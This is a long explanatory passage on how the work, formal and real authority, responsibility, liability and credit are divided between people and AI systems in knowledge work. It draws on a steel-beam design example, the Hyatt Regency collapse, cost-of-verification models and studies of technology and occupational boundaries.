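# How responsibility and authority are divided between people and AI outputs in knowledge work

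## What is divided when AI does part of the work

Knowledge work is work whose product is a judgement, design, text, calculation or program, such as the work of engineers, programmers, lawyers, doctors and researchers. Over the past few years, these workers have given a growing share of it to AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, code and operate other software. In most settings, a person still decides whether to accept the AI's output, and a person is still responsible if it is wrong.

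The dividing line between human input and machine output in a given kind of work falls in very different places. One firm lets an AI system carry out a task from start to finish, while another lets it suggest only the next few lines. Some people explain the difference by what the technology can do, others by institutions, norms and power. The two explanations are hard to compare without distinguishing between doing the work, being in charge of it and being to blame for it, so it helps to separate these in a small example.

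### One beam, six questions

A steel beam in an office floor rests on two supports 6 metres apart and carries 25 kilonewtons per metre. An AI system works out the forces, picks a steel section, checks it against the building code and writes up the calculation. A licensed engineer reads the calculation and approves it.

A short formula gives the largest bending moment (the turning effect that bends the beam) for a beam that rests freely on its two ends under an even load. This moment occurs at midspan and equals wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. Here that is 25 × 6² / 8, or 112.5 kilonewton-metres. The steel must carry this moment within its design strength, and the beam must not sag too far.

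Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, using five language-model agents and a separate program that computes the forces and checks the code limits, including a maximum sag of 1/250 of the span for beams like this one. When a design fails, the program returns the size of each violation and the model tries again, up to ten times. Across 44 test cases, 98.6% of the 440 runs ended in a design that passed. The simply supported and cantilever beams passed every time, even with the repair loop switched off. About six runs failed, all of them on multi-storey frames. When a run fails, the system flags the design and leaves the decision to the engineer.

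People often treat the following questions about the beam as one question.

| Question | Term | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the calculation? | The work | The AI system, from a span and a load that a person supplied |
| Who had the right to approve it? | Formal authority: the recognised right to make a decision or to make an output count | The engineer |
| Whose judgement in fact determined the result? | Real authority: effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right | It depends on how closely the engineer looked |
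| Who must answer for it? | Responsibility: being the one who must answer for an outcome and whom others may fairly blame | The engineer |
| Who pays if the beam fails? | Liability: a legal duty to pay, or to suffer punishment, for harm | The engineering firm and its insurer, perhaps the software's maker too |
| Who gets the credit? | Credit | The firm and the engineer whose names are on the drawings |

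The engineer exercises formal authority through sign-off, in which a named person makes an output official and accepts responsibility for it. US licensing law also requires responsible charge, meaning the engineer must have had direct control over the work before sealing it.

Real authority is harder to identify. Suppose the person who entered the load forgot that the room will hold an archive, and the true figure is 40 kilonewtons per metre. The moment is then 180 kilonewton-metres, 60% higher than calculated. The machine's arithmetic was correct, but the person's choice of load determined the result. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue that a participant in research who controls which evidence or alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape a decision without any right to approve it. They argue that human approval is meaningful only if the approver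 can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial", especially under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

The beam software has a checkpoint of this sort. It draws the beam with its supports and loads, then waits for the user to confirm the drawing before it computes anything. In their experiments, Luo and colleagues scripted those confirmations to default answers so that they could repeat the runs. An engineer who confirms the drawing without checking it contributes about as much as the script did, but still holds all of the formal authority.

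### Where the parts come apart

Authority and responsibility can be held separately, though they are easy to confuse because the same person often has both. A building's owner has the authority to veto a beam because it is ugly, but nobody will blame her if it is too weak. A reviewer who must sign forty calculations a day, and whose manager will not let him send any back, has responsibility but almost no authority. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" in this way. An organisation that expects a person to review an output should give that person time, criteria, access to the evidence, training and the authority to reject it.

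Responsibility and liability can just as easily exist without each other. If the engineer approves the beam without reading the calculation, and a colleague spots the error before anyone orders the steel, the engineer has done something blameworthy, but there is no injury to pay for. If the engineer's employer hired carefully and supervised well, but the beam falls because of the engineer's mistake, the employer may have to pay although it did nothing wrong.

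Accountability, unlike responsibility, is a standing duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. Someone who builds a garden shed is responsible for its roof but does not have to explain the work to a licensing board.

A real steel connection, designed without AI, shows most of these separations. In July 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. The facts are in the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change without the calculations it needed. The structural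 drawings carried the seal of his superior, Jack Gillum.

In effect, no one designed the connection. Duncan testified that he meant the fabricator to do it, and the fabricator took the drawings to mean that the engineer already had. The engineers argued that custom allowed them to rely on fabricators for such details. The court rejected this argument because Missouri's statute made the engineer responsible for the connections "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". Custom may have shifted the design work to the fabricator, as Rechtien concluded in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014), but it could not transfer the legal responsibility. Gillum lost his certificate partly for his own failures and partly for Duncan's.

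The court also distinguished discipline from compensation. To hold someone liable for negligence, the person suing has to show that the breach caused damage. The licensing board could hold the engineers accountable without showing damage, and could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen.

Each part can also shift without the others, as when AI takes on some of an engineer's work but the engineer remains responsible for it. The American Society of Civil Engineers holds that engineers must keep responsibility for their projects whatever software they use, because AI "cannot be held accountable" (ASCE, 2024). *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute's study of US engineering firms and the people who insure, license and hire them, draws on 21 interviews. The interviewees agreed that AI changes how engineers work but leaves responsibility for the outcome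 with the firm and its licensed professionals.

Responsibility could also move if the rules changed. The Missouri judges said the legislature could pass a law allowing engineers to rely on a fabricator's connection designs. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants to require people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. The people who built the beam software would then bear some of the responsibility, even if the software itself did not change.

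Liability is the easiest part to split, since money can be divided by percentage. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the default for simple tools, in which the operator is liable and the manufacturer sometimes is too when the machine departs from its specification. For AI, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a finer division that traces the design decisions behind an output through the chain of people who made them and apportions liability accordingly. A court could then make the software's maker pay part of the cost of a failed beam, even though only the engineer's name is on the calculation.

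Credit has its own rules. Zheng and colleagues note that the standard lists of who contributed what to a research paper may leave out the person who authorised the important decisions.

### What AI agents do now

Of the six parts, the work itself has shifted furthest to AI. According to Zheng and colleagues, AI systems in research now search the literature, write and debug code, analyse data, generate hypotheses, design experiments and help draft the reports. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one organisation lets agents help write requirements, code and tests and analyse legal documents. Another runs them autonomously to reverse-engineer and modernise old software, and a third uses language models to review code that other language models wrote. In structural engineering, *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*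 (2026) reports that an earlier agent reliably wrote the scripts that analyse beams under varying supports and loads. *StructureClaw* (2026) presents a framework for structural-engineering agents and says explicitly that it does not replace professional judgement.

### Two explanations, and how to tell them apart

According to the first explanation, capability determines how work is divided. Capability means how well and how cheaply an AI system can do a task, regardless of the rules about its use. People keep the parts of a job that machines do worse or more expensively, and hand over the rest. This comparison has to include verification cost, which is the time and effort a person needs to establish that an output is good enough to rely on. For the beam, this is low because an engineer can quickly redo wL²/8 by hand. Where checking an answer takes as long as producing it, a capable machine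 saves little time unless people are willing to trust it unchecked.

The rival explanation is that institutions, norms and power determine where the line between people and AI falls. An institution is a durable set of rules with someone to enforce it, such as a licensing law, a court, a contract or a software project's policy on contributions. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which people enforce with approval and blame rather than by law. Power matters because some people write the rules and some people gain from them. An occupation with jurisdiction, meaning a recognised claim to do a certain kind of work, has a reason to defend the line even after a machine can size beams as well as its members can.

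If the institutional explanation is right, some places should have equally capable AI but draw the line between human and AI work differently. The line does vary between organisations. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, several safety-critical organisations confine AI to completing code inside components that humans have defined, while the firm whose agents help with requirements and legal documents gives AI a much wider role. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) finds a similar spread between sectors. Clinicians treat AI output as a suggestion and keep the final decision, whereas in finance automated underwriting systems generate approvals and denials that workers must then communicate to customers.

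But neither comparison holds capability constant. A mistake in a braking system does more harm than a mistake in a web page, so the same model can be good enough for one and not for the other. Diagnosis and loan approval are different tasks, and a model may be better at one than the other. Someone who thinks capability explains how work is divided can therefore accept all of this evidence without changing their view.

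A cleaner comparison keeps the task and the machine the same and varies only the rule for using the machine's output. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system recommends how to allocate work among staff. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same recommendations become default assignments, and an employee who wants to depart from one has to justify it. The system is no better in the second arrangement, yet it has far more influence. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows only that this can happen. Similar evidence from real workplaces would strongly support the institutional explanation.

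Unlike the others, the capability explanation predicts that the line will move when capability changes and the rules do not. The beam software could be used to test this, because adding the repair loop to the same underlying model raised the share of passing designs from 56.8% to 98.6%. If a firm installs that upgrade while the licensing law stays the same, and its engineers stop recomputing the designs, capability has moved the line. Something other than capability is keeping the line where it is if they continue recomputing for years after errors have become rare.

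Such evidence may support different answers for different parts of the work. The engineers might stop recomputing within a month but keep signing for decades, in which case capability would explain who does the work and institutions would explain who approves it. The answer may also depend on when the evidence is collected. Legislatures and licensing boards are slow, so a rule that changes fifteen years after the technology does will seem independent of it in year five and like a delayed response to it in year twenty. Rules can also influence capability, because companies invest in the capabilities that the rules will let them sell.

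The two explanations may also combine, with capability setting limits within which institutions choose. Zheng and colleagues describe research in roughly this way. Scientists may delegate more decisions as evaluation establishes that a system is reliable, while ethics requirements, funding conditions and publication policies shape the arrangement. The beam software has a clear limit of this kind. Its repair loop can thicken the members of a badly laid-out frame but cannot change the layout, so some frames come back to the engineer regardless of the rules. Simple beams are well within the software's capability, and the strength and sag checks create no technical need for a person. If a person must still sign, the reason must be the law, habit, or something the checks leave out, such as whether anyone asked about the archive.

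The mixed view could fit any case unless it specifies how much choice the limits of capability leave to institutions. If institutions have little choice, the first explanation is nearly right and the rules are a detail. If they have a lot, knowing what the machine can do doesn't help much in predicting where they will draw the line.

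## The case that technical capability sets the line

The case for capability is an argument about cost, and it has three steps:

1. Work goes to whoever does it more cheaply at the required quality.
2. The cost and quality of an AI system's output are technical facts.
3. So the line between human and machine work is a technical fact too.

The conclusion is only about who does the work, and leaves open who signs for it. Competition makes the starting point plausible. If one firm pays an engineer $400 for a calculation and a rival gets an equally good one from a machine for $5, the first firm will probably lose bids until it uses a machine too, whatever either firm thinks about AI.

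The argument is weakest in treating cost and quality as technical facts. Someone has to decide what quality the work requires, and someone usually has to check whether the output meets it. Checking can cost far more than running the machine.

### From routine work to measurable work

The argument comes from task-based labour economics, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, in each of which either people or machines have the advantage. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) review this literature and credit David Autor and colleagues with showing in 2003 that computers changed the demand for workers according to how routine their tasks were. Software could add up a ledger because a programmer could write down the steps, but nobody could write down the steps for calming an angry customer. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later modelled automation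 as moving some tasks from people to machines while new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. On this view, machines can take over a lot of the work in a job without the job disappearing.

Banerjee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single organisation. In their model, moving a task from a person to an AI agent saves money exactly when the AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower. The human risks include mistakes, absence and staff turnover, and the AI risks are unreliable output, regulatory breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. The total cost is a weighted average of the costs of the people and AI agents sharing the task, so it is lowest when the one with the lowest cost does everything. A small change in cost can therefore move the whole task from a person to the AI. If the person costs $400, the person does all of it when the AI costs $401 and none of it when the AI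 costs $399.

A rule that reserves a minimum share for people changes the result. Suppose the AI's cost has fallen to $200 and people must do 30% of the task. The firm then pays 0.3 × $400 + 0.7 × $200, or $260. It gives people no more than 30% because they cost more than the AI, but the 30% itself comes from the rule. Banerjee and colleagues take such rules as given, so their model doesn't explain where they come from.

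Whether a task is routine is no longer a good guide to whether a machine can do it, because language models do many things that no one knows how to write down as steps. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the division now depends on whether people can measure the work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) If there is a reliable score for a task, developers can build a system that scores highly on it, however prestigious the task used to be.

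### The cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the computing power and usable knowledge available, so doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating everything. The cost to verify depends mostly on people:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is an expert's wage, t is the time an error takes to come to light, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, reports some errors within milliseconds, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn that an investment was a mistake. In the model, the wait is a cost even when the checking is quick, because the person who approved the output remains responsible until the outcome is known.

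Suppose a checker's wage, w, is $100 an hour and their experience, S, is 2. Verification costs $50 if errors surface after one hour and $2,000 if they surface after 40. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee a failure without waiting for it, but they also charge more. An expert with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more per check.

A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. People can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the verification budget, B, which is the most anyone will pay for a check. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones. The last column of the table shows how an imaginary economy of 100 tasks might be divided among them.

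| Zone | Is the machine cheaper? | Can people afford to check? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 35 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 25 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 15 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 25 |

Machines are cheaper for 60 of these 100 tasks, and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, here 10 tasks, the measurability gap. They point out that it can understate the danger. In this example, 25 automated tasks go unchecked, but the gap is only 10 because it subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but machines can't do more cheaply.

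In this model, firms automate even the runaway tasks, whose output costs too much to check, rather than leaving them to people. They do so because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Who does the work therefore depends on the cost to automate, as the capability argument requires, and the cost of checking determines how much of the output is worth having.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because AI takes over the junior work through which people become experts. In the simplest version of their model, experience (S) settles at the share of time people spend practising divided by the rate at which skill fades. If people spend half their time practising and lose 10% of their skill a year, S settles at 5. If AI cuts practice to a fifth of their time, S settles at 2, and every check costs two and a half times as much. Simulated practice could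 make up the loss. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because each time they correct an AI's work, the correction can become training data for the next system.

This forecast depends heavily on how the model treats the two costs. In the model, computing power lowers the cost to automate without limit, but technology can lower the cost of checking only by making people more expert or by revealing errors sooner. If checking tools improve as fast as the systems they check, the gap need not widen.

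### What the measurements show

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon", which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Few laws, contracts or professional customs change that fast, so if the line in software has moved at a similar pace, capability is the obvious explanation.

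Progress has been slower where success is harder to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a program can check for success. AI then tends to become capable first at the work that is easiest to check. This fits Catalini and colleagues' emphasis on measurement, but it also suggests that the runaway zone may fill more slowly than if the two costs were unrelated. It may still fill, since Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

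OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws on real work inside one company. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates differed widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

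These numbers are better evidence for the capability argument than a comparison between, say, hospitals and banks, because the tasks all belong to the same employer and no licensing law restricts who may monitor a training run. Even with so little regulation, AI's success rate varies threefold between two kinds of technical work. But the rate measures how often the agents succeed at the tasks they are given, not how much of the work they are given. OpenAI's researchers chose those tasks, and they may have kept for themselves the ones they expected the agents to fail. To show that the line follows capability, one would also want to know whether the researchers hand over more monitoring than serving code, and whether they began to hand over more of each as the success rate rose.

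AI can also be expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. For some researchers the figure reached $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. At those prices, AI has to produce work the company would otherwise have gone without, or produce it so much sooner that the speed is worth paying for, rather than just save someone an occasional hour.

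### A rule for handing work over

The cost comparison can be made explicit. A firm should hand a task to AI if

AI cost + checking cost + (probability of an error × loss from an error) < human cost

where the error is one that gets past the check. Suppose the AI costs $5 to run, an engineer spends $150 worth of time checking the output, 1% of outputs still contain an error that would cost $10,000, and an engineer working without AI would cost $400. The total is 5 + 150 + 0.01 × 10,000, or $255. The firm hands over the task.

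Now suppose a rule requires an engineer to reproduce the whole calculation independently, as North Carolina's does. Checking now costs $400, which brings the total to $505 ($5 + $400 + $100), so the firm keeps the task with the engineer even though the AI system is as capable as before.

The $100 for expected losses is too high, because a full reproduction would catch more errors. But even if it caught every error, the total would still be $405. A free and infallible AI would only bring the total down to $400, which is the cost of not using the AI at all. While this rule stands, no improvement in capability can make the AI a cheaper replacement for the engineer.

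The comparison so far ignores the engineer's own mistakes, which Banerjee and colleagues would include. If an engineer working alone also makes a $10,000 error 1% of the time, the human cost rises to $500. Having the engineer reproduce the AI's calculation, at $405 plus a small remaining risk, could then be worth buying. But the engineer would still do the whole calculation, so the firm would be buying a second opinion rather than moving the work to the machine.

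Capability still matters. Suppose the AI costs $5 and the check $150, as before, and that the check catches every failure and a person then redoes the failed task for $400. At OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring, the expected cost is 155 + 0.21 × 400, or $239, which is well below the $400 for using a person from the start. At the 25% rate for serving code, it is 155 + 0.75 × 400, or $455, so the firm is better off using a person from the start. Both tasks need the same check, so the difference in expected cost comes entirely from capability.

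The break-even point also shows why a 50% time horizon doesn't mark the line. Under these assumptions, a firm gains from handing over a task whenever the AI and the check together cost less than the human cost multiplied by the AI's success rate. The firm could profitably hand over work at which the AI fails three times out of four if checking cost a few dollars, but even a 79% success rate would be too low if checking cost $350.

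Institutions also affect the size of the loss, because the firm counts only the part it has to pay. Suppose that 5% of unchecked outputs contain the $10,000 error. A firm that bears the full loss checks, because its expected cost is $255 with the check and $505 without it. If the law lets the firm pass nine-tenths of the loss on to others, its expected cost is $165 with the check and only $55 without it (5 + 0.05 × 1,000). It then hands over the task and skips the check, although the total expected cost to everyone is $505 and a person could have done the work for $400. This is the runaway zone on a small scale. Catalini and colleagues list the wage and the verification budget as institutional quantities and note that liability and insurance rules shift the budget. Their model is often closer to the institutional explanation than one would expect from its equations for computing power.

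A defender of the capability view can reasonably reply that checking is becoming a technical matter too. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer. A proof assistant checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Catalini and colleagues treat such checks as part of execution, which machines can do, and reserve the term verification for what the tests leave out. In the example above, suppose automatic tests cut the cost of the engineer's checking time from $150 to $20 and the remaining errors from 1% to 0.2%. Better technology would then have removed most of the cost of checking, which was a large part of the cost of using AI, and the total would fall from $255 to $45.

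Even when an output passes its test, the test may be the wrong one. A flawless formal proof can prove a slightly different statement from the one the mathematician had in mind. The beam design can pass every strength and sag check when the assumed load leaves out the archive. Another AI system may help find such mistakes, but Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems share blind spots, so the measured amount of checking rises while the output gets no more reliable. Proof assistants largely avoid shared blind spots because they apply fixed rules of logic.

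Automatic checks also lower the firm's costs only if the rule accepts them. If the rule requires an engineer to redo the calculation, a $20 check saves nothing. Defenders of the capability view could answer that authorities write such rules because AI makes mistakes and will relax them once mistakes are rare, so capability would still move the line by changing the rules. That may happen, but the cost comparison doesn't show that it will, because the people who write the rule don't pay the extra $400.

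The quality of AI output, like the checking of it, doesn't depend only on technical capability. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, describe a customer-service policy that tells staff to show empathy before discussing a solution. An AI system follows the policy with a customer who only wants to know the refund amount, and the empathy makes things worse. Experienced staff know this exception, but no one ever wrote it down. The same model might do well at a company that records its exceptions and badly at one that doesn't. Li and Zhao's argument is conceptual. They don't measure how often this happens, and they accept that some failures come from the model's own limits.

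### How much work needs a person's authority

A wider test would compare what AI can do with what people use it for across the whole economy, then estimate how much of the remaining human work exists because of a rule. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) do part of this in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They took 19,281 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and used a language model to split them into 99,157 subtasks, each with a share of the task's time. Three language models then rated every subtask for four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded chatbots to today's agents. They rated how much time AI could save, whether it could complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether people would keep an advantage. The exposure score, out of 100, is the average of these three ratings, with human advantage counting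 against AI.

Across 141 occupations, the rise in the exposure score from the earliest stage to agents has a correlation of 0.71 with the share of workers who report using generative AI at work, and it accounts for about half of the variation in that share. Exposure rose by almost the same amount for software developers and web developers, 57.1 and 56.1 points, yet 79% of software developers use AI and only 43% of web developers do. Some of that difference may be noise, since the sample includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. The survey also counts anyone who uses AI at all, whether they hand over a whole task or ask for a synonym.

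The employment results are harder to explain by capability alone. Over three years, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure, which would fit the worry that junior work is disappearing. But computer and mathematical occupations, where exposure rose the most, account for only 2% of that estimate, while office and administrative support accounts for 42%. Dominski and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

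Raters can give one or more of four reasons for a human advantage in a subtask: physical skill, personal relationships, tacit judgement and "institutional authority". Institutional authority applies when law, regulation, professional rules or social expectations require or strongly favour having a person in the role for others to accept the output as valid. It covers hard requirements, such as an engineer stamping structural plans, and softer expectations, such as a chief executive presenting earnings to shareholders.

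The exposure score combines all of these reasons into one rating, so it does not show the share due to institutional authority. The ratings of time saved and unaided completion give a rough indication, because the models rated each twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for economic, regulatory and organisational constraints. For AI agents, the constraints lower the average score across tasks from 55.4 to 43.6. The models rated human advantage only once, so the whole 11.8-point drop comes from the other two ratings, which must fall by an average of 17.7 points each.

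Part of that drop reflects the price of software and the state of employers' computer systems rather than institutions. But the figure for the technology alone already includes some institutional limits. Every rater received a description of AI agents that lists professional licensure, legal authority and fiduciary responsibility among the things agents cannot replace. The instructions also define a professional standard as one that would satisfy "a supervisor, client, or regulatory body", so a model that follows them has to take into account what a regulator would accept when it rates what AI can do.

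One argument for capability is that the constraints hardly change the order of the tasks, since the correlation between the two versions of the score is 0.97 for agents. If rules moved the line far from capability in some occupations but not in others, one might expect the order to change more. But the raters were instructed to start from the technical rating and work down, which makes the two versions similar almost by construction. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which scores 19,265 O*NET tasks, separates more of the factors involved. It rates how much of a task is execution and, separately, whether a frontier model with the usual tools could do the task to a professional standard, and it treats actual use as a separate matter. A similar rating for whether the law reserves a task for people would make the dispute easier to settle.

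The subtasks also show that the part reserved for people may take little time. Dominski and colleagues put "decision and judgment", where the act of deciding is itself the product, at 6.1% of all task time. In their worked example, preparing a tax return, one of the raters, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged that by the agent stage AI could gather the client's documents, calculate the tax, enter the data and review the return without a person. Together these subtasks make up 80% of the time. People kept the advantage in talking to the client (12%) and authorising the return for submission (8%). If authorisation stays with people only because a rule requires it, repealing the rule would raise the completion rating to 88%, cut the human advantage to 12% and lift the task's score from 71.7 to 77.0, without any change in the software.

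## The case that institutions, norms and power set the line

Two workplaces can own the same machine and divide the work around it differently. The institutional explanation builds on this fact:

1. A given level of capability is compatible with more than one division of work.
2. Which division a workplace adopts depends on rules, on what people expect of each other and on who has more bargaining power.
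3. So institutions, norms and power set the line, and capability does not.

The first premise is enough to show that capability alone doesn't set the line, but not what does, because workplaces could also differ by chance or because of who was on staff that year. The word "compatible" also obscures cost, since some divisions of work, such as having an engineer redo every calculation, may be possible but too expensive to last.

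### One scanner, two hospitals

The best-known evidence for the first premise is the sociologist Stephen Barley's *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (1986, reprinted in Johnson, Langley et al., 2007), a study of the introduction of identical CT scanners in the radiology departments of two hospitals. The scanners combine many X-ray measurements into cross-sectional images of the body. Technologists operate them, and radiologists, who are doctors, interpret the images.

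With ordinary X-rays, technologists and radiologists hardly needed to talk. A technologist took a standard set of pictures, and a radiologist read them later. CT had few standard procedures at first, and the best way to continue a scan depended on what the images already showed. Each scan therefore required decisions along the way, and no one had settled who should make them.

*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells what Barley saw over nearly nine months at two hospitals he called Suburban and Urban. Suburban began with one radiologist and two technologists who knew CT, and two technologists who did not. The radiologist explained what he wanted and why, and within three weeks he was leaving more of the decisions to the technologists. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating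 through the unit. The technologists now knew more about CT images than some of the doctors did, and tried to correct them without appearing to. Both sides were embarrassed when doctors asked the technologists whether a scan showed disease. "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job," one technologist told Barley. The doctors retreated to their office, and the technologists took over the routine scanning decisions.

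Urban began with two radiologists who knew CT and eight technologists who had never used a body scanner. The doctors gave orders without reasons, contradicted themselves and often took the controls. After four weeks, the doctors tried staying away, hoping the technologists would become independent. But the technologists had seen no logic in the orders, so they kept coming to the office to ask, and the doctors answered with derision. Two weeks later the doctors were back at the scanner. After day 105, inexperienced radiologists joined the rotation and the four technologists whom the doctors rated lowest left. The technologists only then began to make a sizeable share of the decisions, with the doctors still in the room.

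The scanner was equally capable in both hospitals, so its capability cannot explain the difference. But the difference may be smaller than Barley thought. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed Barley's data with other statistical assumptions, including that the trend in who made the decisions was a curve rather than a straight line. Under those assumptions, the two departments did not decentralise at different rates or go through different numbers of phases. This undermines Barley's statistical claim more than his descriptions of what people did, because two departments can hand over decisions at the same rate even if the doctors in one sit in their office and the doctors in the other stand at the scanner.

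The study is also an imperfect guide to AI because a 1980s scanner couldn't interpret its own images. Barley observed a line between two groups of people, neither of which risked losing its work to the machine.

The more useful evidence for the institutional view may be that doctors kept the diagnosis in both hospitals, even at Suburban, where the technologists knew more about CT images, at least for a while. The doctors' authority had a real basis in skill, because they knew far more about disease in general. Still, when the technologists knew better about a particular scan, they only hinted. A norm about who may correct whom was strong enough to keep them from openly sharing useful information with doctors in the same room.

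### Relative expertise

Black and colleagues built a simulation from Barley's account to find out why the hospitals diverged. They measured each group's skill as the share of scanning procedures it could carry out. Based on his descriptions, they set the doctors' starting skill at 50% in both hospitals and the technologists' at 30% at Suburban and 10% at Urban.

Under the rules for dividing the work, technologists do every procedure they know, and doctors do those that only doctors know. The groups share the procedures that neither knows, and the more skilled group's share grows with its lead. At Suburban, technologists therefore get 30% of the procedures and doctors get 35% (0.5 × 0.7), while neither group knows the other 35%. At Urban, technologists get 10% and doctors get 45% (0.5 × 0.9), and neither group knows the other 45%.

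People in the model learn by doing, so whoever gets the open procedures becomes more skilled and gets more of them the next day. Urban's doctors start with five times the technologists' skill and take most of the new work, so the technologists barely improve. Under the same rules, Suburban's technologists start close enough to the doctors in skill to get a useful share, and they eventually do most of the scanning.

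A fuller version adds skill at reading the images and lets doctors leave the room when technologists threaten to know more than they do. Black and colleagues ran it for nine simulated months from different starting points. The table shows what share of the possible practical knowledge the staff had at the end, counting the technologists' scanning skill and the doctors' diagnostic skill.

| | Technologists start low | Technologists start medium | Technologists start high |
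|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors start low | 99% | 55% | 75% |
| Doctors start medium | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| Doctors start high | 55% | 81% | 96% |

Two groups of near-beginners end up at 99%, while expert doctors with beginner technologists reach only 55%. The result in the model depends on the groups' relative expertise, because a large gap in either direction stops one or both from learning.

These numbers show that the explanation is coherent, but they are not independent evidence for it, because Black and colleagues built the model from Barley's observations and then checked that it reproduced them. They also assumed that doctors decide who does what. Without that assumption, there would be no reason to expect doctors to leave, rather than technologists to take over, when technologists know more.

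The simulation supports the first premise of the institutional argument better than the second. The two hospitals had the same hierarchy and made a similar change in staffing, but the outcomes differed because managers had hired different people at the start. Hiring is an organisation's choice rather than a property of the scanner, but it is hardly a rule, a norm or a struggle for power. Something similar could happen with AI. If a firm's engineers already know where an AI tool tends to fail, they will probably go on deciding how to use it. Otherwise, those decisions may go to whoever does know, and may stay with them because only the people making the decisions get practice.

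### Jurisdiction and boundary work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave a broader explanation of why an occupation keeps its work in *The System of Professions* (1988). He divided professional work into diagnosis, which classifies a client's problem; inference, which reasons about the problem when the answer is not obvious; and treatment, which acts on it. Occupations claim jurisdiction over kinds of problems, and because several occupations often want the same kinds, one can usually expand only at the expense of another.

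Abbott described three places where occupations make these claims: the law, public opinion and the workplace. Legal boundaries are sharp and change slowly, while workplace boundaries are looser because people learn each other's jobs and do whatever needs doing. Suburban's technologists picked up some diagnosis by working next to a radiologist, but this gave them no legal claim to it. An AI system could likewise do most of an occupation's work long before the law or the public accepts that anyone outside the occupation may do it.

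Members of an occupation try to influence where these lines fall, which sociologists call boundary work. They may argue that outsiders lack the necessary judgement, as physicians have in defending medical licensing, or write rules that exclude certain work, as some open-source software projects have done with AI-written code. They may also let in outsiders whose help they need.

Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (2023), in *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence*, studied boundary work in English law and accounting firms with revenues of £25 million to £250 million. Between 2018 and 2020 they held 34 interviews about how firms were using AI, then 51 more in firms that were introducing it. They also read 876 articles and reports. AI systems at the time mostly searched and sorted information. Kira found contract clauses that a lawyer might want to look at, and InFlo checked a company's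 transactions for signs of trouble, which junior accountants had previously done with spreadsheets.

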